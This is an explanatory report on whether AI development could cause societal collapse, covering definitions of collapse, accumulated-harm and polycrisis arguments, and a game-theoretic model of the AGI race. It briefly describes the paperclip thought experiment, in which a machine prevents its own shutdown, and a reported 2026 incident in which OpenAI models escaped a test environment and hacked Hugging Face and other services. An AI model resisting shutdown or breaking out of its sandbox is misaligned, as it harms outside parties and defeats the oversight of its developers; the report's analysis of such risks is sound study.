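# Could the development of AI cause societal collapse, and what do records of AI harms show?

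## What societal collapse means

Some writers think the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a society to collapse even if no machine takes power, because many separate harms could add up. This is known as the accumulation argument. Others answer that societies absorb such harms, and that a list of the harms AI has already done proves little about breakdown.

Much of the worry concerns the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary: the charter of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while other definitions are based on breadth of skill or the ability to learn an unfamiliar task. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek all name AGI as a goal. Anthropic, Meta and xAI compete with them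 to build the most capable general-purpose models, whatever they call their goal.

AI can cause harm without being AGI. AI harm is damage to people, property or institutions in which an AI system plays a causal part, whether through a fault, misuse or ordinary use on a large scale. Some harms occur in AI incidents, which are reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or police arresting the wrong man after face-recognition software produces a false match. Other harms build up slowly through repeated use and leave no single event to report, as when people lose a skill they no longer practise. A wrongful arrest or a lost skill falls far short of societal collapse, but judging how far requires a definition of collapse, and scholars have several.

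### Three definitions

Most discussions start from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), which treats collapse as a political process. In his definition, a society has collapsed when it rapidly loses a significant part of an established level of sociopolitical complexity. Complexity here means, roughly, how many distinct ranks, roles and institutions a society has and how closely its centre coordinates them. Signs of collapse include weaker central control, less specialised work, less trade, less exchange of information, fewer new monuments and a smaller territory under one government.

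For Tainter, a society can collapse only if it had held its level of complexity, or been moving towards it, for more than one or two generations. He therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he regards as an unsuccessful attempt at empire-building. The loss of complexity must also be rapid, taking no more than a few decades; he classes anything slower or milder as weakness and decline. The society can be any size, so foragers who stop sharing food under stress count as a case of collapse, just as Rome does. In his economic explanation, societies solve problems by adding complexity. The early additions bring large benefits for few resources, but later ones bring small benefits for many, until the structure is no longer worth maintaining.

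The geographer Jared Diamond, who popularized the subject, adds population to Tainter's criterion of complexity. In *Collapse*, Diamond (2005) counts a drastic fall in either one as a collapse if it covers a considerable area and lasts an extended time. He admits that any line between a drastic fall and a milder decline is arbitrary. In a filmed talk, OER Project's *Collapse*, he gives a looser definition that replaces complexity with standard of living.

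Including population loss in the definition of collapse changes it considerably. In *Introducing Collapse*, a survey of the field, the archaeologist Middleton (2017) traces the emphasis on population to Diamond's background in biology, where collapse happens to a population in an ecosystem, and calls it almost the opposite of Tainter's view. Population figures can also mislead. Medieval European states survived the Black Death, and Detroit lost more than a quarter of its people in the 2000s largely because they moved elsewhere.

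*A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) offers a third definition, based on the collapse of a house. A collapsed house no longer gives shelter, the damage affects the whole building, and it cannot be repaired without rebuilding. Similarly, a society collapses when it loses so much collective capacity that basic functions fail across the population and are hard to restore. Collective capacity is what a society can do together to meet needs such as food, safety, health care and order. It includes the capacity of firms, local councils, charities and trade networks as well as governments.

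The comparison with a house also suggests how a society could collapse, since the failure of one wall can leave the beams unsupported and bring down the roof. Steel and colleagues therefore use "collapse" for the failure of a single system, such as a farming system or an insurance market, and reserve "societal collapse" for a cascade, in which one failure causes others and basic needs end up unmet.

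Their example is home insurance in Florida. After the 2004 hurricane season, some insurers went bankrupt and others left the state. American banks usually require insurance before lending on a house, so a failed insurance market would threaten house sales too. Real estate supplied 22 per cent of Florida's economic output in 2018, and property taxes brought in about 30 per cent of local governments' tax revenue. The state had set up a public insurer in 2002, and in 2022 it approved a $2 billion reinsurance fund and then a $1 billion rescue package. The insurance market has not collapsed so far, but people disagree about whether repeated rescues make it safer or only postpone the failure and make it larger.

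### Why collective capacity is the better measure

The third definition works best for a question about AI, so in this report societal collapse means a loss of a society's collective capacity that leaves basic functions widely broken and hard to restore.

AI may change a great deal without breaking anything that people need. Some scholars define collapse simply as large-scale transformation. Karl Butzer and Georgina Endfield, for instance, look for long-term effects on environment, settlement, economy, politics and ideology. Steel and colleagues point out that a worldwide switch from fossil fuels to renewable energy would meet all five criteria, although its purpose would be to prevent collapse. Middleton wonders whether the same definition would cover the founding of the Roman Empire, or votes for British women. A successful AGI would presumably also count as collapse under this definition,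 even if everyone ended up better fed.

The definition would still be too broad with the word "harmful" added. Steel and colleagues imagine a world dictatorship that forces a rapid end to fossil fuels. It might violate human rights on a vast scale while food and power supplies continued. Likewise, a police state that relies on AI surveillance could be a terrible outcome of AI development without being a collapse, so collapse is only one of the things that could go wrong.

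Tainter's measure has a different weakness, because a society can be better off with less complexity. He has himself described how the Byzantine Empire recovered in the seventh century by cutting back its government and reorganising its economy around self-sufficient estates. Under a literal reading of his definition, this looks like a collapse, though it was a way of avoiding one. He also counts inequality as a dimension of complexity, so a society that became more equal while keeping the same variety of roles would move towards collapse by his measure. If AI took over many specialised occupations, people would do fewer kinds of work, and one of Tainter's signs of collapse would appear even if nobody went hungry.

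The two approaches are closer in practice than in theory. Tainter writes that people in a collapsed society can no longer rely on defence, order, public works or deliveries of food, which is close to what Steel and colleagues mean by collapse. They differ over what counts as the collapse itself and what commonly accompanies it.

The capacity definition leaves several things vague. Steel and colleagues say that a loss is pervasive when it affects a majority of the people in a system. By that rule, a country in which 45 per cent of people could not get food would not yet have collapsed. They quote the French politician Yves Cochet, who lists water, food, housing, clothing, energy, transport and security, but they do not say whether all of these must fail or whether one is enough. They also give no minimum duration, saying only that a three-day power cut after a storm does not count.

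The definition also sets no limit on how slowly a society may fall. Tainter allows a few decades, but Steel, Phillips and colleagues assume in *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse* that any collapse would be a lengthy process. Leaving out a time limit makes room for slow harm, which Tainter's limit could rule out before anyone had looked at the evidence.

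The test concerns what a society is able to do, so a government that deliberately starves a minority has committed a crime but has not necessarily lost capacity. Capacity that is enough in good years may be too little in a drought. A society can therefore lose resilience, the ability to take a shock and return to normal, for a long time before any basic function fails.

### Hard cases

The end of the European colonial empires shows why the choice of definition matters. Hierarchies flattened and large territories broke up into smaller ones, which fits Tainter's list of signs of collapse. But Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, observe that most people would celebrate this result, and ask why collapse would be bad if this counted as one. By their definition, a newly independent country collapsed only if most of its people could no longer meet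 their basic needs, which has to be assessed separately for each country.

The break-up of the Soviet Union is harder to classify under the capacity definition. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a survey of explanations of collapse, describes it as a recent collapse brought on by competition with the United States. The break-up fits Tainter's description well, because the union had existed for almost seventy years and lost central control within a few. The planned economy also ended, and in the 1990s output fell steeply and deaths among Russian men rose sharply. But fifteen successor states took over the police, the schools and the power stations, and most people in most of the republics still had food, heat and shelter. Soviet society as a whole therefore probably did not collapse, although its central government and economic system did. Tajikistan is a less clear case, because civil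 war followed independence there.

The western Roman Empire is the standard example. Existential Crunch, a blog that reviews research on collapse, finds very broad agreement that it counts under any definition, but that agreement is about the state. According to Middleton, the political system collapsed in the fifth century and its territory split into independent kingdoms, while Roman civilisation continued to change under other rulers. The effects were also uneven. Lawler (2010), in *Collapse? What Collapse?*, a report on a meeting of archaeologists in Cambridge, describes villages in north-eastern England that held on to Roman ways while their neighbours quickly gave up Latin, Roman-style kitchenware and Roman building methods. Changes in kitchenware are weak evidence of whether people had enough to eat, so calling the fall of Rome a societal collapse in the capacity sense would require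 evidence about food and safety in each province. The answer could differ between provinces.

The Classic Maya decline could be counted as one collapse or many, because the Maya lived in independent states that shared a culture. Between roughly 800 and 1000 CE, large inland cities emptied and their rulers stopped putting up monuments and inscriptions. The region as a whole took far too long to meet Tainter's limit of a few decades, but individual cities may have met it. Archaeologists whom Lawler interviewed disagree partly because they dig in different places. Stephen Houston, who works inland, says there was certainly a collapse there, but he rejects the picture of people dying in the streets. He says the cities lost their elites and became unattractive, and the inhabitants left. Elizabeth Graham, who works on the coast of Belize, sees no crisis there. Skeletons from the area show no increase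 in dietary stress, the population looks steady, and people kept maintaining their terraces and dams.

A fall in population does not show which of these accounts is right. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo ask why the population fell. Starvation, disease and war would point to societal collapse, while migration in search of something better would point to adaptation. Diamond's definition requires only a drastic and lasting fall over a wide area, so it covers both cases.

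### Were they collapses at all?

Some archaeologists doubt that "collapse" is a very useful term for describing past societies. McAnany and Yoffee (2010), in *Why We Question Collapse and Study Human Resilience*, introduce *Questioning Collapse*, a book of essays that fifteen scholars wrote largely in answer to Diamond. They draw on the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt's remark that collapse hardly ever happens if it means the complete end of a political system and its civilisation. They argue that political forms can vanish quickly but kinship and belief change slowly, and that a closer look usually shows societies surviving and regenerating. They also object to portraying some ancient societies as failures, especially those with indigenous descendants.

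Existential Crunch calls much of the dispute over "collapse" and "transformation" a game of semantics. Those who say "transformation" generally accept that the society changed greatly and lost complexity, and they dispute only whether the change was quick, large and permanent enough to be called collapse. Faulseit, in *Resilience and Revitalization After Collapse*, adds that the split matches a difference in research approach, with some scholars looking for patterns across many cultures and others wanting to understand one society in detail.

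The objection that disputes about collapse are merely semantic is about half right. It holds if collapse means a loss of complexity, because nobody has fixed how much complexity a society must lose. But if collapse means that most people can't meet their needs, part of the dispute is factual, and skeletons are evidence. The survival of a language or religion doesn't settle the question, because a people can keep both through decades in which most of them go hungry.

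Even so, if total breakdown has been rare, signs of strain or decline are not enough to predict that AI will cause it, because many societies have shown such signs and carried on. More evidence also survives from palaces than from farmers, so the fall of a court can look like the fall of a whole society. The Egyptologist Miroslav Barta told Lawler that peasants may never have noticed the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom. That is only limited comfort for a modern country, where few households grow their own food and nearly all depend on the same power grids, payment systems and supply chains.

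### What collapse is not

A recession makes people poorer while shops, hospitals and courts keep working. In a passage that appears in RealKM's *Collapse*, Diamond says that most people would not call the American downturn of 2008 a collapse. He says the same of Ireland's "temporary" loss of population in the famine of 1846 to 1851. That is an odd example, because the island still has fewer people than it had in the early 1840s.

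State failure is nearer to collapse. A failed state cannot control its territory, keep order or provide services, and its people often suffer terribly. But Steel and colleagues argue that other bodies may still meet people's needs. They imagine a small island state that loses its land to the sea and whose government dissolves. If neighbouring countries admit the islanders and give them essential services, the state is gone but the society has not collapsed. If nobody takes them in, the society collapses too. Yemen, after nearly a decade of war, has come close to this second outcome.

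A global catastrophe severely harms people across the world, but it does not necessarily cause societies to collapse. A society can also collapse without a global catastrophe, since collapse can happen to a single country. The Black Death killed enormous numbers of people across Europe and Asia, yet the historian John Hatcher, quoted by Lawler, notes that it did not overturn the social order.

Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or an unending global tyranny. A collapse from which people recover is not an existential catastrophe, however many die, but a worldwide collapse with no recovery could be. The distinction matters because much of the writing about AI risk concerns extinction or a takeover by machines. AI might be able to cause a collapse even if it will not kill everyone, and showing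 that it could wreck one country's food supply would be little evidence that it could cause extinction.

### A checklist for collapse

One can apply the definition to a particular harm or forecast by asking four questions. The capacity definition sets the thresholds for the first, second and fourth. The threshold for the third, duration, is partly a matter of judgement.

- Scope: which society is at risk, and how many of its people lose a basic function? The loss should affect a majority of a named population. Heavy damage to one industry or one minority falls short.
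- Depth: can people still get food, water, shelter, safety and health care by some route, even a worse or dearer one? If most of them can, capacity has fallen without collapsing.
- Duration: how long do the functions stay broken? The clock starts when they fail, however slow the slide beforehand. A few days is too short and several years is long enough, with a grey area of months between.
- Reversibility: what prevents repair? Steel and colleagues mention a ruined economic base, a scattered population, entrenched conflict, and a lack of anyone with a reason to pay for rebuilding. How often societies have overcome such obstacles is a historical question, on which Luke Kemp's work on past collapses is one source of evidence.

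## The argument from accumulated harms

A wrongful arrest fails all four of those tests, and so does almost any other single AI incident. Supporters of the accumulation argument can accept this, because their claim is about many harms together. No author spells out every step, but the full argument has five premises:

1. Race: competition to build AGI spreads AI faster than its harms are corrected.
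2. Harm: AI does serious and lasting damage in many areas of life, which weakens society.
3. Trigger: AI can cause or worsen a sudden shock large enough to start a breakdown.
4. Interaction: the harms together do much more damage than the sum of each alone.
5. Non-recovery: the damage could pass a point from which society does not restore its basic functions.

The conclusion is that the development of AI could cause societal collapse.

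Some versions of the argument can omit a premise. A society that declines slowly enough can collapse without a trigger, and AI could spread too fast because it is cheap and useful, even if nobody were racing. The non-recovery premise can mean that basic functions stay broken for years or that they never return. Societal collapse requires only the first, since its definition includes "hard to restore", but several of the authors below mean the second.

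Even if each premise is plausible, it can also be unlikely that all of them are true. Suppose an author's argument depends on all five premises, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. Nobody has measured these chances, so the figures only illustrate how much the result depends on the weaker steps.

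### One blow or many

Most writing about AI and the end of civilisation describes a single catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system, far more capable than any human, causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main example is Nick Bostrom's story of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine stops people from switching it off, because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips, takes over factories and power grids for their resources, and eventually turns human bodies into paperclips too.

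Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The AI systems involved can be ordinary ones, such as trading programs, recommendation systems and surveillance tools. None has to be superintelligent or seek power.

The two hypotheses also differ in how damage spreads. A superintelligence would reach nearly every important system at once, and nothing would counteract it. In the accumulative case, each AI system affects only a cluster of institutions, but the clusters are connected, so one model's error can become another model's input, or a trading fault can set off automatic responses elsewhere. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but the system as a whole still grows more fragile. Near a critical threshold, a small disturbance is enough to break it.

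Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which trivial individual emissions add up to a significant total. The comparison only partly fits. Scientists can add up carbon dioxide emissions because a tonne has much the same effect wherever it comes from. Deepfakes, lost jobs and power cuts have no common unit, and societies repair some of the damage as they go. Her hypothesis describes a kind of process to look for, but she leaves the critical thresholds for how much damage is too much to other work.

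Financial crises may be a better comparison. Drawing on Kasirzadeh's distinction, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes how banks ran down their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell too low, and then a triggering event exposed weaknesses the banks shared. If AI risk builds up this way, people may get no useful warning from early accidents.

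Vredenburgh also suggests why regulators might let such a risk grow. A regulator who judges one AI product at a time sees that it has a large benefit and adds only a tiny amount of danger, and so approves it. Regulators would see the reason for caution only if they considered all the approvals together. This would explain why they fail to correct harms even without a race to build AGI.

The financial comparison gives much stronger support to the premises about weakening and triggers than to the premise about non-recovery. The 2008 crisis did great damage, but in most countries it led to a recession, not a collapse.

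### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh uses a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER" to show how the harms might combine. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is fictional and set in 2040, and its numbers are not forecasts.

By then AI runs much of daily life, and household devices from mirrors to refrigerators exchange data over the internet. Personalised propaganda has damaged public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on basic facts. Criminals break into smart devices, and networks of hijacked machines are used in increasingly sophisticated attacks on power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, and citizens censor themselves because they might be watched.

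Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised replacements have not appeared. Governments have failed to fund an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs with separate technology and finance.

The collapse then unfolds in six steps:

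1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits critical power grids on three continents at the same time.
2. Blackouts put billions of people in the dark and disrupt essential services.
3. Financial markets crash, because AI-driven manipulation had already made them unstable.
4. Protests and riots break out. Years of deepfakes and propaganda deepen the divisions and hinder efforts to restore order.
5. AI errors that were minor in calmer times grow worse and disrupt hospitals and communication networks.
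6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Recovery is by now extremely difficult, and irreversible collapse has become a real possibility.

The story shows clearly how one harm could worsen another. Distrust matters much more when a government has to tell people where to find clean water than it does on an ordinary day. But the catastrophe depends surprisingly heavily on its trigger. In setting out her hypothesis, Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened system, whereas the trigger in the story is a coordinated attack that blacks out three continents. An attack that large might cause a catastrophe in a healthy society as well.

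A fairer test would compare two versions of 2040 that suffer the same attack, only one of which has already been through the manipulation, unemployment and surveillance. If the society without those harms restored power and order within weeks, the accumulated harms would have made the difference. If it collapsed too, the cyberattack on the power grid would be the main cause. The thought experiment cannot show which would happen, because its author chooses the outcome.

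### The polycrisis model

The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) makes a related argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, but his depends less on a single scenario. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. His model consists of three claims, which he labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE.

According to HARMS, AI will cause several distinct kinds of damage. Bales discusses seven: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Not all of them need to occur, but enough of them must. He wants the categories to be natural and useful, because otherwise anyone could lengthen the list with arbitrary divisions, such as counting each day's disinformation as a separate kind of harm.

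INTERACTION is the claim that these harms make things much worse in combination. If one could put a number on each harm, the claim would be:

*harm from all factors together* ≫ *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

Here *h*₁ is the damage the first factor would do alone, *h*₂ the damage from the second, and so on, and ≫ means "is much greater than". Three harms of 10 units each would add up to 30 if they were independent, so for the claim to hold, the total must be far above 30. For instance, cyberattacks could make it harder to keep knowledge of dangerous weapons secret, and people alienated by inequality might believe disinformation more readily. Bales puts most weight on a general mechanism, in which some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the rest.

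Finally, CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm will "cause or constitute" an existential catastrophe. The word "constitute" means that the accumulated harms could themselves be the disaster, without a separate trigger. However, some of the outcomes Bales has in mind, such as an extreme and lasting concentration of power, could be existential catastrophes without being societal collapses.

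Bales wants to show only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve further study. He compares his work to NASA's study of possible failures before a space mission. Engineers can examine what would happen if a valve failed without first proving that it will.

His model also depends on three assumptions about the coming decades. The first is that no single actor dominates the world, so power remains spread among governments, companies and other human institutions. The second is that change is fast but slow enough for people to engage with it, with the help of AI tools if necessary. The third is that nobody builds an insatiable agent like the paperclip machine. These assumptions describe how the process begins, and Bales allows that it could end in a very different world. Because his case starts from something close to present conditions, it is useful to readers who find a sudden machine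 takeover far-fetched.

Bales's largest omission, a deliberate one, is AI's benefits, including the possibility that AI helps defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. He also sets aside interactions that reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. This is reasonable in a study of how things could go badly wrong, but it means the model cannot be used to estimate how likely a collapse is, because a society's collective capacity depends on what AI adds as well as what it takes away. Bales acknowledges that a full evaluation would have to show why the benefits would not prevent the harms.

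### The activist version

Some campaigners think the process is already well advanced. Remmelt Ellen coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try safety research. He has written that "we are near societal collapse" after two centuries in which companies expanded resource-intensive technology. He thinks AI companies are now speeding this up by automating the expansion.

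Three of his charges concern things companies already do. They take books, art, photographs and personal data from the internet to train their models, without asking or paying the people who made them. They treat workers as interchangeable parts, a complaint he develops in *Artificial Bodies* (2024), a short illustrated book about machines replacing people. They also pollute, because data centres use large amounts of power and water, and making and recycling hardware releases toxic chemicals. The charges form a loop, in which companies spend their profits from automation on more hardware and use it to automate more work.

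The paper *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis* (2025) links language models to existing crises in the environment, community wellbeing and cultural diversity. Data centres add emissions, electronic waste and demand for water and minerals to a world that already faces heatwaves, floods and wildfires.

Ellen claims more than the philosophers Kasirzadeh and Bales, who describe how societies might become fragile in future. He says societies are close to collapse now. If so, the rest of his argument would be much easier to make, because even a small additional harm could cause collapse. But he does not measure how close they are, and the harms he alleges do not show it. An artist whose work a company took has suffered an injustice, but that loss does not by itself make it harder for a country to feed people or keep order. The pollution is real, but a unit of coal power does the same damage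 whether it runs a data centre or heats a home. To show that AI in particular is causing societies to collapse, one would need to know how much it adds to the total damage.

The philosophers also say only that catastrophe is possible, whereas some activists think extinction is nearly certain if AGI is built and persists. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post explaining a protest group's campaign, puts the risk above 99 per cent over a long enough period. It argues that an AGI that had taken over people's jobs and managed their environment would keep producing failures, and that nobody could control them all.

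A small yearly chance of extinction adds up to near certainty if it stays constant, but not if it falls quickly enough. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the total chance passes 99 per cent after about 460 years. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that control has fundamental limits which no amount of learning could overcome, and evidence about scraped art or polluted water has little bearing on that claim.

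The three versions rely on different premises:

| Premise | Kasirzadeh | Bales | Ellen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Not required, though MISTER includes rapid and unmanaged deployment | Not required at the start; competition later pushes people to hand tasks to AI | Central, as corporate expansion drives the harms |
| Harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, and already severe |
| Trigger | Yes | Possible but unnecessary | Unnecessary |
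| Interaction | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly through the loop of profit and expansion |
| Non-recovery | Yes, as a possibility | Yes, though the permanent loss need not be a collapse | Yes, with extinction as the end |

### How much follows

"AI could cause societal collapse" is one of several conclusions that people draw from this argument. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. AI adds some strain to societies.
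2. AI raises the chance that a society somewhere will collapse.
3. AI could be a main cause of a collapse, in a society that would probably have held without it.
4. AI could be a main cause of a global collapse.
5. AI could be a main cause of a global collapse that is irreversible.

Evidence that AI could cause serious harm does not automatically show that it could cause societal collapse. Bales uses the WannaCry cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million, to suggest how costly AI-enabled attacks might be. If AI led to ten more attacks of that size every year, they would strain the service, and patients could suffer. But the attacks would cost less than 1 per cent of the service's annual budget, and they would not suggest that Britain was about to collapse.

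The second conclusion holds only if a society has little capacity to spare and AI's overall effect, including its benefits, leaves that society worse off. If AI does harm in a poor country but also helps keep its hospitals and power grid running, the chance of collapse there could fall.

AI can contribute to a collapse without being a main cause of it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the example of automation that causes mass unemployment, leading to political instability and societal breakdown. If this happened in a country that was also suffering a drought and a civil war, the unemployment might have been decisive, or the country might have collapsed anyway, and a count of lost jobs would not show which was true. Chin criticizes writers on catastrophic AI risk for rarely giving concrete, step-by-step accounts of how present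 systems would lead to such harm. Without those steps, it is hard to say what would have happened if AI had been absent.

Countries can often help their neighbours, so for a global collapse, many societies would have to fail at about the same time, or the failures would have to spread faster than help. Dependence on the same few AI models could make this more likely, since one fault might then affect banks, hospitals and power companies in many countries. Backup systems and alternative suppliers would make it less likely.

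The widest gap lies between a severe disaster and a permanent one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, insist that disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation and that collapse does not imply extinction. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse, and a state in which people survive but can never regain meaningful influence over their future. Their accounting can be written as:

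*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

*E* is any of the three permanent outcomes, and *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if *C* happens. The last term covers permanent outcomes that happen without such a catastrophe, for instance because people gradually hand over control to machines and cannot take it back.

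An example with invented numbers shows how much *Q* matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If humanity then has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a permanent outcome, the catastrophe contributes only 0.1 per cent to existential risk. If that chance is 50 per cent, the contribution is 5 per cent, fifty times as much. Better evidence about cyberattacks or unemployment might change the estimate of *P*(*C*) without helping much to estimate *Q*.

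Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, so their framework cannot show whether the risk is large or small, but it is useful for finding missing steps in an argument. For example, they point out that a failure to recover by some chosen date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Someone who predicts an irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. The MISTER scenario does not explain this, because it ends with the world at war and its future undecided.

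## Competition to build AGI as a cause of harm

The race premise, that competition to build AGI spreads AI faster than people correct its harms, rests on economic reasoning. A developer that releases a model first can win customers, investors and skilled staff, and a state that leads may gain military and economic power. If a developer's model causes an accident, other people bear part of the harm, so the developer will tend to take more risk than is good for everyone. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also hacked four other services. OpenAI lost time and money, but the owners of those five services had to deal with intrusions they had done nothing to cause.

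### A model of the race

A race can be dangerous even if a disaster would also harm the developers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show this with a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

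A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two developers, A and B, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Each then cares only about its own chance of being first with an AI that works safely. If each can either take full precautions or cut them to 0.8, their chances are:

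| | B takes full precautions | B cuts to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A takes full precautions | A 50%, B 50% | A 32%, B 54.4% |
| A cuts to 0.8 | A 54.4%, B 32% | A 40%, B 40% |

When A alone cuts its precautions, its score rises by 0.2 and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 68 per cent. Its AI would be safe only 80 per cent of the time, so its chance of winning with a safe AI would be 54.4 per cent (80 per cent of 68).

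Whether or not B cuts, A does better by cutting, getting 54.4 per cent rather than 50 if B does not cut and 40 per cent rather than 32 if B does. The same is true of B, so both cut and each gets 40 per cent, less than the 50 per cent each would get if neither cut. With both cutting, the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 20 per cent.

If the developers can choose any safety level, they go on cutting. Each gains from going slightly lower than the other until they reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its level alone. For *n* teams it is:

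*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. In the example *s* is 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent and each developer's chance of success is only 25 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of a disaster rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. A developer that gets some benefit from its rival's success has less reason to take risks. Doubling *µ*, which makes skill matter more than risk-taking, also removes the danger.

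Armstrong and colleagues also find, to their surprise, that information about capability increases the risk. If the two developers in the example knew each other's capability, the chance of a disaster would be about 67 per cent instead of 50, because a developer with a narrow lead would cut its precautions to avoid being overtaken. The present situation is uncomfortably similar, since companies publish their models' test scores and can see roughly who is ahead.

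The model describes a single race with one winner and one possible disaster. In practice, several companies can sell AI systems at the same time, and the accumulation argument concerns many smaller harms. The model also doesn't allow for developers learning from a small accident or governments changing the rules after one.

A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that developers need some safety for their AI to work at all. This is true of harms to customers, since few people would pay for a programming assistant that deletes their files, but less true of harms to outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, could not protect itself from an unreleased OpenAI model by cancelling a subscription. *AI race*, an online encyclopedia entry, also notes that describing AI as a winner-take-all contest may itself make cooperation harder.

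### Examples from other industries

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors describe a corporate AI race and a military one. They argue that decisions that make sense for each competitor can be disastrous for all of them. For instance, a government might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI weapons if it believed that holding back meant a 99 per cent chance of losing a war.

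Hendrycks and his co-authors take their corporate examples from older industries. In the 1970s, Ford sold the Pinto although its own tests had shown that the fuel tank could explode in a crash. The repair would have cost $11 a car. Boeing rushed out the 737 Max to compete with Airbus, without enough testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect similar pressure to make AI companies cut corners and to make other organisations hand more and more work to AI, because any that refuse will lose to competitors that use it. The second effect is closer to the race premise, which is about how fast AI spreads.

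These cases show that competition can cause fatal accidents, but they were chosen because they ended badly. Airlines also compete fiercely, and flying has become very safe. Competition led to the 737 Max crashes, but after the second one, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft until Boeing had fixed it. So the race premise depends as much on whether anyone can stop an AI company until it fixes a dangerous system as on how hard the companies compete.

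### Evidence that the race weakens safeguards

AI companies have sometimes made their safety rules depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to disclose the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Even with those conditions, the policy resembles the situation in the table above, where one developer's cut to safety gives the other a reason to cut too.

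Anthropic had a firmer rule, which committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to manage them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The model of competition would predict this, since a developer can lose the lead by making a promise that binds no one else. But dropping a promise to pause is different from cutting precautions, and the decision would have done direct harm only if Anthropic had later gone ahead with training that the old rule would have paused.

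In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They may have signed for different reasons, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of which charge is right. The Center is also behind Hendrycks's account of the race, so the statement and that account are not independent.

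Anthropic had defended its pace in August, three months before the statement. It argued that its safeguards were solid enough to continue, and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If its argument is correct, Anthropic can compete hard without being reckless. The race model excludes this possibility because in it every precaution reduces a developer's lead.

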